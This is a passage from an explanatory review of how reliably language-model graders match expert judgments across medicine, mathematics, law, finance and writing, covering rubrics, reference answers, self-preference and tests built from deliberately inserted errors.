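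But the experts' 58% agreement with one another is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance with two options. The 95% confidence interval for the grader's figure runs from 54% to 80%, so it includes the experts' figure. Any grader that usually sides with the majority will also agree with individual experts more often than they agree with one another, because two experts can disagree even when one of them is in the majority. With five votes per pair and 58% agreement, a grader that sided with the majority on all ten pairs would have agreed with between 72% and 78% of the judgments. GPT-5.5 sided with the majority on eight pairs, which is a respectable result, though a 3–2 vote is weak evidence about which report was better.

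### Graders that fall short

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, tested graders on 620 questions that US physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, in June 2026. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions. In a blind comparison, 149 physicians judged which of two answers to a question from their own specialty was more accurate, more useful in practice, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

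Feng and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting rankings of the four systems. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs, so each tau can be converted into the number of pairs in the same order.

| Grader | Average tau with physicians | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
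| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 3.8 |
| All three combined | −0.07 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 2.4 |
| Random order | 0 | 3.0 |

Combining the graders did not help. The panel did worse than two of its three members.

These figures probably make the graders look worse than they are. The graders generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, and differed over the other three systems. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so a grader that reversed those two would be counted as disagreeing over a difference that may not exist. The physicians' verdicts were also noisy. They typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, and the weighted kappa between two physicians was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five questions and only 0.09 on ease of verification. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians invited completed the survey,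 and OpenEvidence ran it, although an outside statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The study is evidence against using these graders to rank systems of similar quality, but it is weaker evidence about how well they judge individual answers, because Feng and colleagues don't report how often a grader agreed with a physician on a single comparison.

In school mathematics, the graders' shortfall is harder to attribute to disagreement among humans, because the human markers agreed closely. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten answers to 14 high-school exam problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. The four automated graders received the problem, a reference solution with marks for each step, and a transcript of the answer. When a second person marked 50 of the answers with the same scheme, the two human marks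 were identical on 82% of them and never differed by two points or more. The best grader, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the human mark on 38% of the answers and differed by at least two points on 26%. The weakest, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched on 26% and differed by at least two points on 49%.

### Does a detailed rubric explain the difference?

Differences in the rubrics explain part of the variation in agreement. The physicians' questions came with no rubric, and the graders in law and finance had a long one. But the mathematics graders also had a detailed marking scheme, and it was clear enough for two people to apply it almost identically.

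A better explanation may be the kind of decision the rubric requires. In the law and finance benchmark, each verdict is a yes or no on a single point. The mathematics graders had to decide how many marks to deduct for a mistake and whether the steps after it could still earn any. The chemistry study also fits this explanation, because both of its scales had written definitions for scores of 0, 1 and 2, but the graders did better on the one that required less working out.

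*BenGER*, the German law benchmark, offers some further support. Its main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the reviewers most on the parts of the rubric with structured criteria and least on presentation and form, even though terminology and formal correctness seem easier to check than legal reasoning. The rubric breaks the reasoning into definite steps, while good presentation is partly a matter of taste.

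These studies used different models in different fields, and none of them varied only the rubric. The pattern suggests that a better rubric may increase agreement, but it can't show by how much.

### Finding the mistake and still giving the marks

Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the human mark by at least two points. In 26, the disagreement was about how heavily to penalise an error; in 20, it was about gaps in the logic; and in 18, it was about missing steps or unusual presentation. Gemini was too generous in all four of the cases they describe at length.

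In one case, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then use the result in several further parts. The student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini identified this as a major error but gave credit for the later steps because they followed correctly from the wrong function, and it awarded 11 marks out of 14. The human marker gave 2 because, under the marking scheme, the error invalidated the work that followed.

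Another student claimed that a sequence was geometric after checking only its first few terms, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini flagged both faults but deducted little. It gave 10 marks, and the human marker gave 5. A third student found the correct area of a triangle without showing how the side lengths followed. Gemini treated the missing algebra as done and gave full marks, while the human marker gave 9.

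The first case is partly a difference in marking policy, because some examiners award marks for correct work after a mistake. It is still an error by the grader, because the scheme it was given set a different policy. The case also shows that a grader's comments can be more accurate than its marks. Anyone measuring a detection rate has to decide whether the grader must fail the answer or only name the mistake, and the two rules could give very different rates for the same grader.

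Different prompts did not fix the problem. The share of large misses rose from 29% to 35% with a separate checking stage and to 31% with several agents voting. When shown two marked answers to the same problem, the two best graders, Qwen and Gemini, still agreed exactly with the experts less than 40% of the time. An explicit rule about when later steps can still earn marks might work better and would be easy to test.

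Subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct Gemini's marks, because Gemini doesn't overmark every answer by the same amount. It gave 9 marks too many in the trigonometry case but exactly the right mark on 38% of the answers, and a fixed deduction would make those marks wrong.

Automated graders are also not always lenient. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini was on average as strict as the reviewers, although the six graders tested differed in strictness. A team therefore has to measure leniency for its own grader and task, ideally on weak answers as well as good ones, because an average over mostly good answers can hide it.

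### Who wrote the answer

Mao and colleagues also had language models imitate students and write 224 answers to the same 14 problems. People marked these answers in the same way, and all four graders did better on them.

| Grader | Exact mark, student answers | Exact mark, model answers | Off by 2 or more, student answers | Off by 2 or more, model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38% | 58% | 26% | 17% |
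| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 68% | 29% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 52% | 41% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 37% | 49% | 43% |

The two sets had a similar mix of good and bad answers, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Mao and colleagues argue that models make more predictable mistakes than students do. When they converted the faulty passages into numerical representations of their meaning, the models' errors formed tighter groups than the students'. A small language model also predicted the next step more easily in a model's faulty reasoning than in a student's.

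Untidy writing seems to be a minor factor. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly graded student answers in a standard format, and the grades for 89% of them were still off by at least two points. Errors in transcribing the handwriting could explain some of the gap, though the team removed answers where these errors seemed likely to affect the grade.

In German law the difference was reversed. The graders in *BenGER* did worse on model-written solutions than on human-written ones, whether the standard was the blind reviewers or the mark given by the case's author. When the replacement test used the author's mark, GPT-5.4-mini did at least as well as three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but it matched none of them on model-written ones. On the most basic question, whether the solution reached the correct result, its correlation with the reviewers fell from 0.76 to 0.62. Only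 15 solutions were model-written, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The two findings can both be true. In the mathematics study, most of the model-written answers came from small models, whose mistakes may have been easy to spot. In the law study, the answers came from a mix of systems that included the strongest then available. These systems often wrote long, fluent opinions that said little about how the law applied to the facts, a weakness that a grader could easily miss. If this explanation is right, a grader's accuracy depends on how visible the mistakes are, and the author matters only because different authors make different mistakes. Either way, a good result on one kind of author doesn't show that a grader will do well on another. If a school tests a grader on chatbot answers, the grader may do much worse on pupils' work.

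### Graders that prefer their own answers

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, more highly than experts do. GPT-5.5 showed strong self-preference in the medical study. The physicians placed its answers last on all five questions, but GPT-5.5 rated them far more favourably, especially for accuracy and usefulness.

Answer length is another possible reason. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and the physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and more complete. A grader that gave less weight to length would have rated these shorter answers higher than the physicians did, even if another model had written them. But Gemini and Claude judged the same pairs and came closer to the physicians' rankings, so length can be the whole explanation only if GPT-5.5 grades short answers differently from both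 of them.

Kuroki and colleagues looked for the same effect in chemistry and found very little. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 scored its own reasoning 0.04 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 did, and Claude scored its own 0.01 points higher than GPT-5.4 did. These differences are too small to show that either model favors its own reasoning, but without confidence intervals they can't rule it out.

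*BenGER* gives several reasons to think self-preference had little effect on its results. One is that graders from different companies ranked the 12 legal AI systems in nearly the same order. If each had strongly favoured its own model family, the rankings would have differed more. A weaker reason is that the graders agreed less with the reviewers on model-written solutions, which the paper calls the opposite of what favouritism would produce. But a grader that gave extra marks to solutions from its own family would also agree less with the reviewers on those solutions.

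That argument doesn't rule out a preference that all the graders share, such as a liking for model-written text in general. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found what looks like such a preference. They had 105 people with experience of writing AI papers compare drafts of literature reviews on topics they knew. Some drafts were by people and the rest by nine AI systems, and the experts didn't know who had written which. They ranked the human drafts first, and the AI systems won only 23% of their decided comparisons against them. When Qwen3-235B graded a sample of 500 comparisons, the human drafts came eighth out of ten.

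Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.47 between the experts' and the grader's rankings of overall usefulness, though their published ratings give a somewhat higher figure, about 0.64. Most of the disagreement arose because the grader badly underrated the human drafts. It was good at telling better AI drafts from worse ones, and without the human drafts its ranking of the nine AI systems had a correlation of 0.97 with the experts'. It also showed little favouritism towards its own family, ranking each of Qwen's two systems only one place higher among the nine than the experts did.

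Checking Qwen against a second model would not have exposed the problem, because DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with Qwen on 75% of the comparisons of overall usefulness, while the experts agreed with Qwen on 61%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that both models reward fluent, polished text. Differences in length or layout between the human and AI drafts could also have influenced both models. Adding examples of expert judgments to Qwen's prompt raised its rank correlation with the experts to 0.79, so at least part of the bias can be corrected.

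The gap between graders and experts also appears with models other than Qwen. Zhao and colleagues tested graders built on GPT, Claude and Llama models, and adding expert examples improved each of them. Examples chosen for their relevance to the drafts being compared helped more than the same number chosen at random.

This kind of bias matters most when a grader compares AI with people. Even if the grader ranks models perfectly, it could give the wrong answer about whether a model can replace a professional. But the bias isn't inevitable. In *BenGER*, the automated grader scored solutions that people had written with AI help 15.7 points higher than unaided ones, and blind reviewers, who graded a smaller sample, found a gap of about 14 points. Any bias towards AI-assisted writing there was small. That grader had a detailed rubric and a reference solution, whereas Qwen had only a short prompt.

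### How far the experts agree

The literature-review study also shows that a grader's apparent success depends on the experts it is compared with. The experts and Qwen judged each pair of drafts on five questions.

| Question | Grader–expert agreement | Expert–expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which draft covers the literature better? | 59% | 83% |
| Which supports its claims better? | 55% | 56% |
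| Which has the better structure? | 60% | 64% |
| Which suggests better research directions? | 62% | 56% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 61% | 86% |

The grader's agreement with the experts hardly changes across questions, while the experts' agreement with one another ranges from 56% to 86%. The grader would therefore seem better than an expert if judged only on research directions, but it is far worse on overall usefulness. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the larger gaps, because the grader always had to pick a winner and received half credit whenever the experts had called a tie or rejected both drafts. Even so, the grader's agreement rate matches the experts' on claims and research directions more because the experts often disagree on those questions than because the grader judges them well.

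The other studies fit this pattern fairly well. The grader of research reports beat a standard of 58%. Where experts agreed more, as on the mathematics answers and the design of chemistry experiments, the graders fell well short of the standard. This is partly because a higher standard is harder to reach.

Law and finance is the main exception, because the experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, which is too high for a grader to match by guessing. Even there, the figures don't show whether the grader or the expert was right when they disagreed.

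## Does an expert-written answer or rubric make the grader reliable?

An expert-written answer usually improves a grader's verdicts, especially on questions the grader can't answer itself, because it no longer has to solve the problem first. But a reference can be wrong, and even a correct one can lead the grader to reject a sound answer that uses a different approach. A rubric narrows each decision, but the grader still has to apply each criterion as written.

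### Questions the grader can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested the effect of reference answers directly. Nine financial analysts wrote the 160 questions in BFF-Bench and the reference answers to them. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' chat benchmark. Six language models each answered all 200 questions, and people marked the 1,200 responses.

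Five of the six models then graded the responses. The researchers varied what the grader saw besides the question and the response:

- no reference
- the grader's own answer to the question
- the expert's answer
- a reference answer to some other question
- the expert's answer, edited by a person so that its final result was wrong

In single grading, the grader marked one response as correct or incorrect. In paired grading, it had to choose between a correct response and an incorrect one. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the grader's choice changed.

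The graders had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each grader got right from those it got wrong. The table shows the kappa between the human markers and GPT-4o, which answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, more than any other model.

| Reference in the prompt | Paired, questions GPT-4o got right | Paired, questions it got wrong | Single, questions it got right | Single, questions it got wrong |
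|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| The expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o graded pairs of responses using its own answer as the reference, its kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on the questions it couldn't answer. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to picking the correct response roughly 58% of the time instead of 93%, where guessing would give 50%. With the expert's answer as the reference, its kappa on those questions was 0.83. The other four graders followed the same pattern. On the questions they had got wrong, their paired kappas were between −0.08 and 0.35 with their own answers and between 0.56 and 0.92 with the experts'.

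A good reference could make up for a weaker grader. In single grading, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the human markers more closely when given expert references than GPT-4o did without them.

An expert apparently doesn't have to write the reference. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders together had a kappa of 0.69 when given expert references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked, and the margins of error overlap. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with an unrelated one. An expert could therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing a new one. The drawback is self-preference. Graders wrongly passed their own responses more often than those of other models, and the gap was especially large when they had also written the reference.

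These figures probably make expert references look slightly better than they are. The human markers had the same reference as the grader and were told to grade "as if the reference is correct". High agreement therefore shows partly that the grader and the markers applied the same answer key in the same way, which is good evidence of correct grading only if the key is right.

### Newer graders and mathematical proofs

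The graders in this experiment are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other four were weaker on the finance questions. Current models would answer more of these questions correctly, so a missing reference would probably do less harm. But researchers often build new benchmarks from questions that current models get wrong, and a reference is most useful to a grader on those questions.

The closest tests with newer graders use competition mathematics. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. Six automated graders then scored the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme (a kind of rubric), both or neither. For four of the graders, the table gives the average distance, in points, between their scores and the experts'.

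| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

GPT-5 without expert material graded slightly better than GPT-4o with a marking scheme, so a stronger model can partly replace that material. But GPT-5's error still fell by 40% when it had the scheme. Without any material, o3 overrated weak proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, by 1.7 points on average. It also underrated strong proofs, and its scores for them rose by 0.8 points when it had the solution and the scheme. Ma and colleagues think a grader needs this material to judge how far a proof has got towards a solution.

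As in the finance study, part of the improvement comes from shared instructions, because the experts had used the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its scores moved further from the experts', even when the new scheme came from the same model and prompt as the original. The original scheme helped o3 both judge the mathematics and divide up the marks as these particular experts did.

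*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit with 14 models, several of them released in 2026. The models graded 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the best grader had a weighted kappa of 0.53 with the experts. With both, every grader stayed below 0.70, while two experts reached 0.76 with each other. Providing the solution and marking scheme produced an average gain of only 0.06. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without them, because they often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

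How the grader uses the material seems to matter too. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rated how fair each defence was, returning most often to the marks that looked promising or uncertain. With the same solution and scheme, Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa was 0.45 for a majority vote of 16 ordinary gradings and 0.63 for this method. Kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All these figures are imprecise because they come from only 48 solutions.

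### When the reference is wrong

MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4 for its 40 maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked them and found that 15 were either wrong or inconsistent (the final answer was right but the reasoning was invalid). They rewrote them before running their experiment, but anyone who had used the original references had graded more than a third of these questions against a faulty key.

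The references that people had deliberately made wrong lowered the graders' overall kappa to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for no reference at all. Most of the added errors were rejections of correct responses. These rejections are consistent with following the references, since a correct response conflicts with a wrong reference. A grader that followed the wrong references perfectly would reject nearly everything and have a kappa of about zero. The graders stayed above zero mostly because of muddled reasoning, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed when they didn't. In some cases, though, the grader identified the reference as wrong and did not follow it.

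Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied this overruling in 13 graders. For each short factual question, they replaced the reference with a false answer of the same type and wrote two responses, one matching the true answer and one matching the false answer. The graders had to judge by the reference in the prompt, so the right verdict was to pass the response that matched the false answer.

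When the reference answers to science questions were replaced with randomly chosen false ones, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the responses matched the false reference, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 50%. GPT-4o seems to have done nearly that, since the graders' most common error was to reject a response that agreed with the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when the false reference was an answer the grader already treated as correct. The graders could grade against the reference, but tended not to when it contradicted what they had learned in training.

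Among newer models, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, and the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. Lee and colleagues also tried prompting with detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step, but none of these prompts helped much.

Following the reference this closely helps only when the reference is right. If a tax threshold changed last month, a grader should use the new reference rather than what it learned in training. But if the reference contains an error, a grader that follows it will fail every correct answer to that question without flagging a problem. GPT-5's result therefore makes it more important to check references. In the finance study, the human markers graded as if the reference were right but could report suspected errors in a notes box.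 A grader's prompt could include the same option.

In the finance study, GPT-4o followed expert references well, even on questions where they contradicted its own answer. A likely reason is that those references were correct and included working that showed why, unlike a reference that gives only a false name.

### Sound answers that look different

A correct reference can still mislead a grader if it is only one of several good answers. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared teaching assistants on a proof-based university course with a grader built on o3-mini, which had the instructor's solution and a rubric. On 30 students' answers to a five-part problem, the grader chose the same category for solution quality as the graduate assistants 67% of the time, while the graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed 87% of the time. On the last part, which built on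 earlier ones, the grader agreed with the graduate assistants 33% of the time, and the two groups of assistants agreed 93% of the time.

The grader sometimes marked a proof down because its approach differed from the instructor's. It also treated small errors as serious and objected to skipped steps that the course allowed. Mahinpei and colleagues didn't count these problems separately, so their study shows that the instructor's solution can mislead a grader, but not how often. The study also covers only one course and one small, older model.

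An incomplete answer can have a similar problem. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, used an automated grader to compare GPT-4o's answers with official ones, and two of the researchers checked the grader's verdicts.

| | People accept the answer | People reject the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts it** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Grader rejects it** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

If the human judgments were correct, the grader caught 97% of the flawed answers but also rejected 15% of the sound ones. It would have put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, compared with 72% from the human judgments. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific. This grader was too strict, whereas the proof graders without references were too lenient on weak work. In the finance study, however, expert references reduced both missed flaws and false alarms, so using a reference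 doesn't always mean accepting more false alarms to miss fewer flaws.

An obvious remedy is to tell the grader that other methods are acceptable. Ma and colleagues compared this instruction with one that required strict adherence to the marking scheme. The flexible instruction worked better for o3, whose average error was 0.96 points, compared with 1.10 under the strict one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did slightly better with the strict instruction, perhaps because they gave credit too easily under the flexible one. The differences are about 0.1 points, so they only suggest that the instruction should be matched to the grader.

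### How experts vet references and rubrics

For BFF-Bench, the analysts drafted questions and answers, and the team kept only questions that were difficult, self-contained and unambiguous. Other analysts then reviewed each reference answer. A reviewer who found a possible error wrote a new answer, which went through the same review. Each reference also had to show the full reasoning, because without it a grader can't tell a sound response from one that reaches the right figure by luck or by two errors that cancel out. Writing and vetting all 160 questions took about 160 hours. Researchers can also use the resulting answers as base answers and insert errors into them.

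Laboratory science needs a different starting point, because a procedure can be plausible on paper but impractical at the bench. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared published protocols with versions that working scientists had adapted for their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks with weighted rubrics. At least two scientists, each with a relevant PhD and three or more years of experience, reviewed every task. The team kept only tasks with one of the two highest ratings for relevance, scientific soundness, rubric accuracy and overall quality. These steps protect against invented problems and careless criteria. They protect less well against rubrics that overlook other valid answers, since a scientist's change may be only one of several that would have worked.

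But a grader can still misapply a carefully vetted rubric. Sivakumar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra as their grader and had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of the tasks. The two models gave the same mark (0, 1 or 2) on 81.2% of the criteria. Claude's average score was 47%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The gap was widest for Claude's own answers, which Claude scored at 66% and GPT-5.6 Terra at 55%. Self-preference could explain this, though the gap also tended to be wider for better answers in general. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from 4 to 8 points, which excludes zero, although Sivakumar and colleagues describe the two graders as not significantly different. No expert marked the answers, so we don't know which grader was more accurate.

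### Reversing the criterion

One way to test whether a grader applies a criterion is to reverse the criterion's meaning and see whether the verdict changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The study used 1,000 conversations with answers from two small models, Gemma and Llama, and another model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, which is also small, changed its verdict on 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

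Bagaria and colleagues argue that a grader that reads the criterion should change its verdict whenever the criterion is reversed, but this is true only if the two versions are exact opposites. If a criterion is "gives the correct dose" and its reversal is "gives an incorrect dose", an answer that never mentions a dose meets neither, and the right verdict is "not met" both times. The grader marked both versions "not met" in 82% of cases for Gemma's answers and 65% for Llama's, and marked both "met" in only 1% and 3%. The low rates of change may therefore reflect incomplete answers and imperfect reversals as well as a poor grader.

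Bagaria and colleagues ran a second experiment whose result is harder to explain away. They kept the criterion fixed and had a model write one answer that met it and another that violated it. Qwen judged both answers correctly in 38% of the 493 pairs, judged both incorrectly in 18%, and gave both the same verdict in 44%. About 60% of its individual verdicts were therefore correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

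They also trained a program to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without seeing the answer. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of "met" verdicts and the share of "not met" verdicts that the program got right, so guessing scores 50%. This doesn't prove that Qwen ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and a program could learn to recognise them.

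### Rubrics for long pieces of work

Stronger graders do much better, even on material that is hard to check. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as graders of work by AI agents, systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks. The work consisted of research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens (word pieces) and complete records of coding sessions averaging about 49,000. The grader saw one piece of work and one criterion at a time, and decided whether the work met it.

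The researchers first removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached. Two groups of people then independently labelled all 2,458 remaining items, agreeing on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the disagreements. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item. The table shows balanced accuracy against the final labels.

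| Grader | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best graders roughly matched the people, even though the comparison slightly favours the people because their own labels helped determine the final ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as old and small as the grader in the reversed-criterion test, did little better than guessing. That test is therefore a warning about small, old graders more than about current ones.

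Even good graders have weak spots that don't show in an overall score. In the coding sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 88% on criteria about planning but only 72% on criteria about tool use, which require checking actions throughout the record. Peng and colleagues also describe a subtler error, on a criterion that an assistant should not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refused to paste a secret key into the chat, but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The grader judged the assistant's conduct in general and marked the criterion as met because the refusal was right, overlooking that the assistant had cited the rule.

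### Taking away the reference or the rubric

For writing tasks, a reference text may help a grader more than a rubric does. In *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with backgrounds in writing scored texts by nine models. The researchers then paired the texts and counted how often an automated grader preferred the same one as the people did. When the task was to write a whole piece from a short instruction, the grader agreed with the people on 92% of pairs if it had a professional reference text, a rubric and a list of desirable traits. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56% without the reference. Guessing would give 50%. When the task was only to fill a gap in an existing text, agreement fell less, from 88% to 76% without the rubric and 72% without the reference.

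In the proof study, by contrast, the marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. The experts had used that scheme to score the proofs, so it gave the grader a lot of information about their marks. Good prose is harder to break down into criteria, and an example may convey the expected standard better than a list. The example doesn't have to be written by a human. In the 10.5% of cases where reviewers in blind comparisons preferred a model's text to the professional's, Feng and colleagues used the model's text as the reference.

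## How is a test with deliberately inserted errors built?

Researchers build a test with seeded errors roughly as follows.

1. Choose base answers that experts have checked.
2. With an expert, list the kinds of mistake that matter in the field and decide how serious each one is.
3. Copy each base answer several times and insert one error into each copy, by hand, by a fixed rule or with a language model.
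4. Have an expert confirm that each change is wrong and that it matters.
5. Add clean controls and copies with only harmless rewording.
6. Give the copies to the grader in random order, with its usual prompt and no hint that anyone has inserted errors.
7. Score the replies by a definition of detection chosen before the first run.

Many published tests skip a step, usually one that needs an expert's time.

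### Base answers

If a base answer is already flawed, a grader may reject the copy with an inserted error because of the original flaw. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) planted 480 errors in answers to database questions, using only answers labelled correct. But the scoring system under test withheld between a third and two-fifths of those answers even before the errors were added. Counting every withheld copy as a catch would overstate the system's detection rate, so the study also did a separate count limited to errors planted in answers that the system had let through.

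Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, checked their base answers less strictly. They reviewed a quarter by hand and argued that the quality of the rest was not critical, because they only wanted to know whether an inserted error lowered the score. That is reasonable for scores, since an imperfect answer can still lose marks, but it doesn't work for pass/fail grading, where another error can't change the grade of an answer that already fails.

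Vetting can also cover only part of an answer. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) took many of its base answers from multiple-choice questions in medicine, law and science, and had GPT-4o expand each correct option into an explanation of three to five sentences. The exam's answer key covers only the option, not the explanation GPT-4o added.

### Kinds of error and how serious they are

Test designers can take error types from the literature. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, collected mistakes that earlier studies had found in medical AI answers, and a panel of clinicians helped revise the list to 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications, omitted safeguards and unnecessarily sending a patient to hospital. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) instead built its seven categories from mistakes that researchers and domain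 experts found in answers to scholarly questions. The experts often pointed out answers that were only partly wrong, which is a good reason to include partial errors in a test.

Different types of error should also test different grading skills. *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark, inserted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual errors that misstated a rule or formula without changing any digit. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* included omissions, such as deleting a contraindication or a jurisdictional exception from text that still looked complete. Omissions test a different skill from false statements because the grader has to notice that something is missing.

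Results need to be reported by error type, since the overall detection rate depends on the mix of errors. A grader that catches 90% of slips and 30% of conceptual errors detects 60% of all errors if the two types are equally common, but 84% if nine errors in ten are slips.

Severity is harder to define, because a small change to the text can do great harm, as when a misplaced decimal point turns a safe dose into a fatal one. The expert should therefore decide in advance how many marks to deduct for each error. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) shows why. The study used seven copies of a project on earthquakes, each with one planted error. The errors ranged from invented data to a broken table cross-reference. The unchanged project averaged 95%, and only the invented data lowered the mark substantially. Little or no deduction is reasonable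 for the broken cross-reference, but not for another of the seven errors, a headline that misreported the project's main finding.

That study also used a single base answer. Seven copies of one project are weak evidence of how a grader would treat other projects, so a test needs many base answers as well as many errors.

### Four copies of the lease answer

Abigail's lease shows how much depends on the way an error is inserted. A researcher could make these four copies:

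| Copy | Period in 2023 | Expense | Accrual | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | Nine months | 10,500 × 9/12 = 7,875 | 4,875 | Yes |
| Error carried through | Eight months | 10,500 × 8/12 = 7,000 | 4,000 | No |
| Error left inconsistent | Eight months | 10,500 × 8/12 = 7,875 | 4,875 | No |
| Harmless rewording | Three quarters of a year | 0.75 × 10,500 = 7,875 | 4,875 | Yes |

A reader who has never heard of IFRS 16 can catch the inconsistent copy with a calculator. Eight twelfths of 10,500 is 7,000, so the calculation contradicts itself. A test made of inconsistent copies would therefore mostly measure proofreading. The carried-through copy, which is the eight-month answer from earlier, contains no such contradiction.

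A reference answer can reverse which copy's error is harder to catch. The wrong figures in the carried-through copy won't match the reference, but the final figures in the inconsistent copy will, so a grader that compares only the results will pass it.

Even the carried-through error can be caught with a calendar more than with accounting knowledge. To test whether a grader knows the standard, the researcher has to change the accounting rule used in the answer. For example, a copy might state that Abigail records rent when she pays it, giving an expense of 3,000 and no accrual. These figures are consistent with each other, so only a grader that knows the correct rule or has the reference would catch the error.

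Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, ran a similar comparison on 720 correct solutions to maths problems. In one copy of each solution, they replaced only the final answer, so that it contradicted the working. In another, they also replaced the original answer wherever it appeared in the working.

| Grader | Accepts a wrong answer that contradicts the working | Accepts a wrong answer that the working repeats |
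|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 18% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6 | 34% | 54% |
| R1-distill | 71% | 62% |

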